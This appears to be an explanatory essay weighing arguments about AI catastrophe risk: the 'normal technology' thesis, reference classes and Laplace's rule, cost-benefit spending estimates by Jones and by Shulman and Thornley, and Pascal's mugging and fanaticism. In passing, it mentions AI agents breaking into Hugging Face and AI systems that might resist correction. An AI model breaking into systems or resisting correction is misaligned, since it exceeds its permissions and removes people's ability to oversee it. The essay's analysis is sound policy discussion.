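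Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that their argument about slow adoption does not cover every danger. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of the labour market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), but he considered AI's risks abnormal because even its developers do not know which dangerous abilities will emerge. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company, so their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on protections outside the model.

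The best evidence for this view comes from cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. The argument is more speculative for biology. AI may supply information, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological materials.

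Many of these protections do not exist yet. The Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up calls governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and warns that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. It describes its thesis as both a prediction and a prescription, which makes the thesis awkward to use as a forecast. A reader can agree that governments should build these defences and still doubt that they will do so in time.

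Another difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome but give no probabilities for the others, so readers can't tell from their essay whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. Someone could accept their median outcome and still share the AI experts' estimate of the risk.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

People who want to get a probability from the historical record have to decide what to do with a count of zero. Twenty harmless technologies do not prove that the next one will be harmless, any more than twenty safe flights prove that an aircraft cannot crash. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

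(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before anyone has seen a case, every frequency from 0% to 100% is equally likely. It therefore gives a probability of 1/2 when there are no cases, and each case in which the event does not happen lowers that probability. If none of 20 major technologies has caused a catastrophe, the rule gives the next one a 1/22 chance of causing one, or about 4.5%. If humans have existed for 300,000 years without going extinct, it gives a 1/300,002 chance of extinction next year, or about 1 in 300,000.

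Those two results cover different outcomes and different periods, but they still differ when compared for the same outcome and period. None of the 20 technologies caused extinction either, so the rule also gives a 4.5% chance that the next one will. For yearly records, after n years without an extinction, the chance of at least one in the next k years is k / (n + k + 1). The table uses k = 74, the number of years from 2026 to 2100, and treats AI as the next technology.

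| Past cases counted | Extinctions so far | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years of human existence | 0 | 0.025% |
| 100 technologies | 0 | 1% |
| 20 major technologies | 0 | 4.5% |
| 81 years since the first nuclear weapons | 0 | 47% |

Every row uses the same fact, that humanity has not gone extinct, yet the highest figure is nearly 2,000 times the lowest. Few people would accept 47%. It is so high because 81 years is a short record for forecasting the next 74, so the rule's starting assumption still strongly affects the result. The figure for technologies has the same weakness. A historian could count 20 technologies or 100, depending on choices such as whether to treat the railway and the steam engine as one invention or two, and the difference changes the answer more than fourfold.

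Other reference classes include disasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned participants in the 2023 project started from the arrival of humans, which quickly led to the extinction of several other species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster counts five large animal species that encountered humans, three of which died out. Laplace's rule then gives a (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%, chance of extinction the next time a more capable newcomer arrives.

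When forecasters agree on the reference class, they can also agree on the probability. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Karger attributes the agreement to data covering millions of years. For extinction from nuclear war, where no such record exists, the experts' estimate of 0.5% was about seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%.

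Even if everyone accepted past technologies as the right reference class for AI, their record could not settle the dispute. If every major technology had a 3% chance of causing extinction, which was the AI experts' median for AI, there would still be a 54% chance that 20 in a row would not cause it (0.97²⁰). At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the chance would be 93%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one.

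### Whether AI belongs with earlier technologies

People who are more worried about AI reply that it does not belong in the same class as earlier technologies. People decided what a steam engine was used for and where, and could switch it off when it proved dangerous. AI agents already choose their own steps towards a goal, and a sufficiently general system could replace the human judgement that kept earlier machines in check. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will be more transformative than anything before it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that adoption will be slow, that the speed of progress is limited, and that people can control an AI system safely without aligning its goals.

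The usual answer is that every important technology was unprecedented in some way. Kapoor and Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up that self-spreading malicious programs were once new too. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software makers responded with safer browsers, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws. If being unprecedented were enough to exclude a technology from the class, each of the 20 would have been excluded when it was new, and nobody could have learned anything from the others.

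This answer works against a general appeal to novelty, but some new features matter more than others. Even the worst computer worms left defenders free to repair their machines, so success against worms would be a poor guide to dealing with an AI system that could resist correction. The 40 years that electricity needed may also be a poor guide, because people spent much of that time working out how to redesign factories, and a capable AI system might do such work far faster.

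Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, in regulation, experiments and organisations' habits, and that a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They think that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard, but this claim looks less secure since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. If they are wrong, they think they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

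That admission greatly affects a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI will behave like earlier technologies, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% if it does and 20% if it does not. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that AI will not behave like them.

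## The view that a small chance of a very large loss justifies action

Economists and philosophers who favor spending heavily to reduce even a 1% or 2% chance of an AI catastrophe base their case on what people already pay to avoid small risks of death. Their case therefore doesn't depend on a high probability of catastrophe or on concern for distant generations.

### What a small cut in risk is worth

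Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide whether safety measures such as crash barriers are worth their cost. This value is the total amount a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that are expected to save one of them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, they would pay $10 million in total and save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

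Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

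If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.9% is worth $10,000 per person, or $3.3 trillion for a country of 330 million people. These are one-off sums that cover the rest of a person's life. Someone who has ten years to reduce the risk could pay the $10,000 as $1,000 a year.

The calculation is more reliable for the smaller cut in risk, because economists measure the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and people find each further dollar harder to give up. Few people could pay $100,000, which is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). The calculation also uses a person's own chance of dying, which can be much lower than the chance of a catastrophe. For example, a 1% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity gives the average person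 a 0.1% risk of death.

### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to extinction. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, but the episode shows that people will accept large economic losses to avoid deaths.

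In his model, AI either causes extinction at the end of a period, normally ten years, or never does. Until then people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. If they spend x, the chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In his baseline, Jones sets the risk at 1%, treats half of it as removable, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

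With these settings, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Over ten years that adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which leaves 0.5^1.58, or about a third, of the removable risk. The chance of extinction falls from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when Jones alters one setting at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
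| The risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People have 20 years to act | 10.2% |
| Future people equal in number to today's also count | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with settings drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs gave at least 1%. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

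In a third of the runs, the model's recommended spending was zero. People in the model should spend nothing if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which happens when the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to bring the recommended spending to zero, and so is making spending a fifth as effective.

The model's result therefore still depends on disputed probabilities. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a median of 0.03% for extinction caused by AI by 2050, and at that level the baseline result is to spend nothing. The share of runs in which spending is justified also depends on Jones's guesses, because the settings for each run are drawn at random from ranges he chose. He had no data on how well a large safety budget would work.

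The baseline result also conflicts with Jones's own figures. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life, but paying 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000. The model appears to count the benefit of ten years' spending but the sacrifice of only one. If it counted all ten, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best share to spend would be zero. Any spending would be worthwhile only if the risk, or the effect of money on it, were about two and a half times as large. These settings come from the March 2025 draft, but Jones still concludes in the published chapter's abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

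A rougher estimate in the same paper gives a smaller budget. Jones thinks it plausible that spending 1% more would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. If the risk is 1%, people should then spend about $1,000 each in total. Another 1% would then cost $10 and lower the risk of death by one in a million, which is also worth $10. Jones presents the result as 1.8% of GDP, since $1,000 is 1.8% of what an American consumes in a year, but spread over a decade it comes to $100 per person a year, or about $33 billion for the whole country.

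### Shulman and Thornley's list of measures

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use a different method, asking whether specific measures are worth their cost, and reach a similar scale of spending. The measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole list to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years.

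They count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least 5 billion people. For the next century, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which together give about a 1.85% chance of catastrophe per decade. On these estimates, an American's risk of dying in such an event in the next ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

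Shulman and Thornley assume that the measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, which is at least five ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at the low figure of $7 million each. They also suppose the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

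The argument depends mostly on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds that match what people know about our own. They think the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. This makes the claim easier to judge but adds no evidence for it, since nobody has observed how often such measures prevent a catastrophe.

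But their conclusion can still hold despite a fairly large error. On their conservative figures, the $400 billion pays for itself if it has about a 1-in-1,600 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. At most $10 billion of it goes to AI safety and governance, and that part would pay for itself with about a 1-in-65,000 chance. Someone who has no idea whether a trillion dollars would make AI safe can still think that $10 billion has a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a disaster. Uncertainty about effectiveness is a much stronger objection to spending 8% of GDP than to a budget of this size.

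Shulman and Thornley deliberately do not rely on the value of future generations. Many longtermists, people who are especially concerned that the far future goes well, consider it an overwhelming loss if future people never exist. A government that acted on this view could justify cutting pensions and medical care for a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept such cuts.

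They also think that the extra spending would achieve little, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If early detection has already halved the second chance, they would reduce it by only 0.25 points.

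### The level of risk and the change an action makes

In all these calculations, the benefit of an action depends on how much it lowers the risk. Defenders of AI safety work often overlook this. Critics compare the work to a Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward, and defenders reply that the comparison fails because the risk from AI is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this reply uses the wrong probability.

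In one thought experiment, God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to rig the toss in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but handing over the wallet barely changes that chance, so the high risk is no reason to pay.

The value of a statistical life shows how much this matters. Suppose that a country of 330 million people can choose between two programmes that cost $1 billion each:

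| | High risk, negligible effect | Low risk, large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without the programme | 30% | 0.1% |
| Reduction in that risk | One in a billion | 0.05 percentage points |
| Lives saved in expectation | 0.33 | 165,000 |
| Value at $10 million per life | $3.3 million | $1.65 trillion |

The first programme wastes nearly all of its money, although it addresses a risk 300 times as high. The level of risk still limits what an action can achieve, because nobody can remove more than 0.1 percentage points from a risk of 0.1%. An action that removes a fixed share of a risk also achieves more when the risk is higher. But a risk may be high because it is hard to reduce. Someone who expects disaster because they think alignment research is hopeless has less reason to fund that research than someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks the research would help.

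Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making the difference is too high for the comparison with Pascal's mugging to apply. He points out most of his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and chief executives who will make the main decisions. This is weak evidence of influence, since millions of other people are equally close. The case is easier to make for governments. In the discussion of his post, Thornley agreed that if the risk is high, it is safe to assume the world or the US government could do something about it.

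A commenter there added that many tiny contributions can make a large one. If 10,000 people together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each person lowers it by an average of one in a million, which saves an expected 330 lives in the United States alone.

### Costs and side effects of precautions

A precaution can cost more than the money spent on it. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether safety spending can be separated from slowing AI down, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. In Jones's model, people give up some consumption, but their precautions never reduce their income. (An earlier model of his does weigh faster growth against the chance of extinction.)

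A difference in cost can decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. A rule that lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person. If it also lowers incomes by 1% for ten years, it costs about $8,500 per person and is narrowly worthwhile, but at 2% it costs about $17,000 and is not. Delayed medicines would add to the cost, while preventing harm from smaller accidents would reduce it.

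Some precautions may increase the danger. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids, which some leading researchers who worry about extinction oppose developing because people could also use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. With AI, careless companies could catch up if careful ones slow down. If a measure has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 0.02 points. The measure is then worth $2,000 per person, compared with $10,000 if it were certain to lower the risk by 0.1 points.

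Governments have also spent little on reducing the risk from asteroids. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI. She then estimates the value of a life implied by American spending on asteroid defence. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion of spending lowered the risk to the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. That would save about 4,100 lives in expectation, at around $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the value per life Jones uses.

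Chevalier suggests several reasons for the gap. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find it hard to judge such small probabilities. Governments may also hope that others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects every country. Her figures show that governments may well reject budgets that pass a cost-benefit test, but they don't show that the test is mistaken. In a 2023 poll she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence.

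Shulman and Thornley's calculation partly addresses the problem of waiting for others, because the benefits of the measures they list exceed the cost even if only American lives count. It does not address Chevalier's further worry that other countries might respond to American limits on AI by taking more risks themselves. In that case the reduction in risk would be smaller than 0.1 percentage points, however much the United States spent.

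### If later risks stay high

Some philosophers go well beyond what the cost-benefit case requires and argue that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny cut in its probability has astronomical value. Thorstad (*High risk, low reward*, 2023) accepts their ethical assumptions for the sake of argument and shows that a high risk of extinction can undermine this conclusion.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future after this century begins is then

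v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, because people probably won't be around for long. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% raises the chance of survival by 10 points. Survival is worth 5v, which is this century's v plus the expected 4v after it, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a risk of 2% raises the chance of survival by only one point, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth at most v. A cut of one percentage point is worth ten times as much at a risk of 2% as at 20%, so a more pessimistic view of the risk makes the same cut less valuable.

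If the risk stays at 20% per century, making later centuries more valuable adds little to the value of reducing it. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v, where v is the value of this century. If every century is worth v, cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them is worth about 0.56v.

Reducing the risk again has astronomical value if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16v, but only 0.4v if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. The person should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, survival is so unlikely that they would do better to enjoy the time left.

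Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so soon and so far. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while the risks that worry people most come from technology. He adds that governments may not spend as wisely as the model assumes.

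Even a very small risk adds up if it never goes away. If humanity faced a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction every thousand years, it would have only a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues in another paper that leading models leave out such risks and overstate the value of prevention by many orders of magnitude.

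AI may be an exception. *High risk, low reward* explicitly leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes superintelligence as a transition that people either survive or do not, so the danger may not persist afterwards, though it accepts that some risk could remain. Whether preventing an AI catastrophe has astronomical value therefore depends partly on what the world would be like with superintelligence, which is even harder to forecast than whether superintelligence will arrive.

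The cost-benefit case for protecting people alive today barely depends on whether extinction risk persists. Someone with 40 years left to live who faces a constant extinction risk of 20% per century loses about 4% of those years on average. Persistent risk would therefore lower the value of saving that person from about $10 million to $9.6 million.

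## Whether the reasoning still holds when the probability is tiny

Multiplying probabilities by losses gives sensible results for decisions about sea walls and crash barriers. When philosophers apply the same method to far smaller probabilities and far larger stakes, it leads to choices that almost everyone finds absurd. Critics of work on AI risk often say that the work relies on this kind of reasoning.

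### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal life in heaven outweighs anything a person could gain by not believing in God. Infinite rewards raise their own problems, so *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version in which everything is finite. A stranger demands $5 and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. That number takes only six symbols to write but is unimaginably large. With two arrows, the same notation gives about 7.6 trillion. With three, it gives a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

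The short notation matters because common mathematical versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is. One more arrow barely lengthens the stranger's threat, so the number of victims grows much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that if an AI system reasoned like this, the slightest difference between such tiny probabilities would override everything else in its calculations. He would sooner have doubted his grasp of rationality than paid the $5, but he had no satisfactory solution.

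Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, puts numbers on the puzzle. His Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day. A mugger without a weapon claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return for the wallet. The expected gain is

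10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal has to give in to the mugger because he values each extra happy day as much as the one before, without limit, can't be certain that the mugger is lying, and ranks his options only by their expected value. A lower probability would not have protected him, because the mugger names the reward only after hearing the probability. If Pascal had said 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the mugger would only have needed to promise more than 10¹⁰⁰ days.

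One way to resist the mugger is to believe bigger promises less. Earlier in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would bring back 100 livres, but thinks 20,000 livres much less likely. Baumann (2009) remarks in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger does not object to this. If Pascal's probability falls at least tenfold each time the promise grows tenfold, a bigger promise never raises the expected reward. But the probability has to keep falling at that rate however large the promise gets, and Pascal gives up this defence when he states one probability that covers any promise.

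Others answer that a magician might just as well reward people who refuse to pay, so the two possibilities cancel out. But with rewards this large, they would have to cancel exactly, because any remaining difference would still determine whether one should pay.

### Fanaticism and the devil's trades

Pascal's mugging relies on a general claim that philosophers call fanaticism. This is the claim that for any sure good, however great, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite reward is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept this, because if the sure good is worth v and the probability is p, a p chance of any reward worth more than v/p has a higher expected value. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* treats fanaticism as an apparent counterexample to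 expected value theory and argues for a more moderate theory.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in the probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it, so refusing seems foolish.

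| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades the person has given up a certain year of life for almost nothing, and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond to a series of trades, each for a ticket with a slightly lower chance of a much larger reward. A person can take every trade, which they call recklessness and others call fanaticism. A person can stop at some point, which means refusing any increase in the reward, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. They call this timidity. Or a person can rank each ticket above the one before but not rank the last above the first, which makes the ranking inconsistent.

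Timidity looks less sensible once its most natural justification is spelled out, which is that value has an upper limit, so beyond some point more happy years add almost nothing. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to the limit, and a person faces a coin toss between those years and an hour of misery. The person can raise the good prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years by accepting one extra second of misery if the coin lands the other way. Someone who is timid for this reason has to refuse, because the extra second matters more than all the added years.

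An upper limit on value also makes decisions depend on unrelated events. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe may already be near the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add only trivial value. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, uses this and similar results to argue that people should accept fanaticism, since rejecting it is worse. Rejecting it may also make people absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper adds that they would sometimes need arbitrarily precise probabilities to know which option is best. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, and estimates about AI are especially imprecise.

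Recklessness has its own paradox, the St Petersburg gamble. It gives a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A reckless player would therefore swap any prize, however large, for another turn. The reckless must also prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager.

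In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that rationality permits a range of attitudes towards extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. If he is right, two people can give the mugger different answers without either making a mistake. On his view, calling an argument fanatical isn't enough to refute it, but people also don't have to accept its conclusion just because the expected value was calculated correctly.

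### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest way to justify refusing the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas trace this idea to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. The naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and the mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. Monton leaves the exact figure partly to each person's judgement.

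Whether a risk falls below a probability threshold for ignoring it depends on how finely someone divides it up. Suppose an aircraft has 100,000 parts, and each has a 1-in-2-million chance of failing and causing a crash. An engineer who ignores any risk below one in a million would check none of them, and the aircraft would have a 4.9% chance of crashing. Dividing a risk among people has the same effect. If each of 8 billion people accepts a one-in-a-million chance of death to avoid a trivial inconvenience, about 8,000 of them will die.

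A rule of ignoring outcomes below some probability threshold also gives different results depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten more happy years is far above any plausible threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and a person who listed them separately would have to ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the rule, which they call tail discounting. Instead of ignoring individual outcomes, people set aside the very best and worst results of each option, up to a small total probability, and use them only to break ties. People then no longer ignore happy decades just because someone describes them in more detail. But the rule still gives odd results near the threshold. A probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a probability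 just above it of creating a single life. And if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the rule still allows someone to sacrifice any sure good for an 11-in-a-million chance of something large enough.

Tail discounting would not remove AI risk from a calculation either. If the threshold is one in a million, someone who puts extinction at 3% cannot treat it as an extreme tail. If a government lowers the risk from 3% to 2.99999%, the benefit counts in full because the probability of extinction is still far above the threshold.

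To dismiss that benefit, people would have to ignore small changes in probability as well as small probabilities. Suppose a town will always accept a modest improvement in return for a one-in-a-million increase in its chance of destruction. After a million such trades its destruction is certain, even though it considered each increase too small to matter.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen rejects three arguments that ignoring small probabilities would undermine longtermism, according to the summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. The first is that extinction is too improbable to count, the second is that the future contains too few people once unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds are left out, and the third is that nobody has a large enough chance of making a difference. She replies to the third by looking at what people can do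 together, and suggests that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

Her figure shows that the result depends heavily on whose decision it is. A government that ignored probabilities below one in a million would fund the whole billion-dollar programme. If it divided the money into a thousand equal grants and judged each separately, it would fund none of them, because their average chance of success would be 1 in 100 million.

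### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem while studying climate change. In 2009 he showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from an uncertain danger is infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. It requires a fat-tailed distribution, meaning one in which extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average.

The table shows two invented cases. In both, each possible loss is ten times the previous one, but its probability falls a hundredfold at each step in the first case and only tenfold in the second.

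| Loss | Probability, falling fast | Added to expected loss | Probability, falling slowly | Added to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million | 1% | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.001% | $10 million | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.00001% | $1 million | 0.01% | $1 billion |

The expected loss in the first case never exceeds $1.12 billion, no matter how many rows one adds. In the second case, each row adds another $1 billion, so the total has no limit.

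People have few observations of extreme warming, so they do not know how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and Weitzman showed that this ignorance makes the tail fatter. He also assumed, as economists often do, that losing a further dollar hurts more the poorer people are. In his model, this harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and it grows faster than the probability of ruin shrinks. The model then sets no upper limit on how much people should give up today to make their descendants slightly richer. Weitzman took this result as a warning that a cost-benefit analysis may depend almost entirely on what the analyst assumes about the worst cases, not as a reason to give up everything.

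William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the harm has to grow without limit as people approach total ruin. The second condition implies that a society would give up nearly all it has to remove an infinitesimal chance of losing everything, and no society behaves like that. If the harm from the worst outcome is finite, however large, the expected loss is finite too.

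Most calculations about AI meet Nordhaus's condition. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 8.3 billion people alive today would be a loss of $83 quadrillion, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $830 trillion. That sum is finite, so Weitzman's infinity doesn't arise in Jones's model or in Shulman and Thornley's list of measures. It could arise if someone counted future people without limiting their number.

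The more modest part of Weitzman's argument does apply to AI. If most of the expected loss comes from outcomes that nobody has observed, the estimate of that loss can be no more reliable than the guess about how quickly probability falls as outcomes get worse.

### What critics mean by "Pascalian"

People who call AI risk Pascalian may mean that the risk is tiny, that any one person's effect on it is tiny, or that there is little evidence for it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that some people also wrongly apply the term to anything with very high stakes, whatever the probability. House insurance, for example, covers a high-stakes risk, but people don't consider buying it a Pascal's mugging.

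The label does not fit most published forecasts if it means that the risk is too small to act on. Gregory Lewis, who works on reducing existential risk, points out that societies routinely act on risks of around one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one in a million flights end in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Even so, airliners are designed to be able to fly and land on the remaining engine, pilots rehearse the emergency in simulators, and people consider these precautions prudent. The 2026 panel's median for an AI catastrophe by 2050, assuming slow progress, is 1%, which is 10,000 times as high as one in a million. The lowest median from the 2022 tournament was the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by 2030, which equals one in a million.

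The complaint is much stronger against arguments in which a huge future population makes up for a tiny probability. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If only the 8.3 billion people alive today count, the same reduction is worth 83 lives. Nearly all of the value in his estimate comes from people who may never exist, which gives anyone who rejects fanaticism a reason to distrust it.

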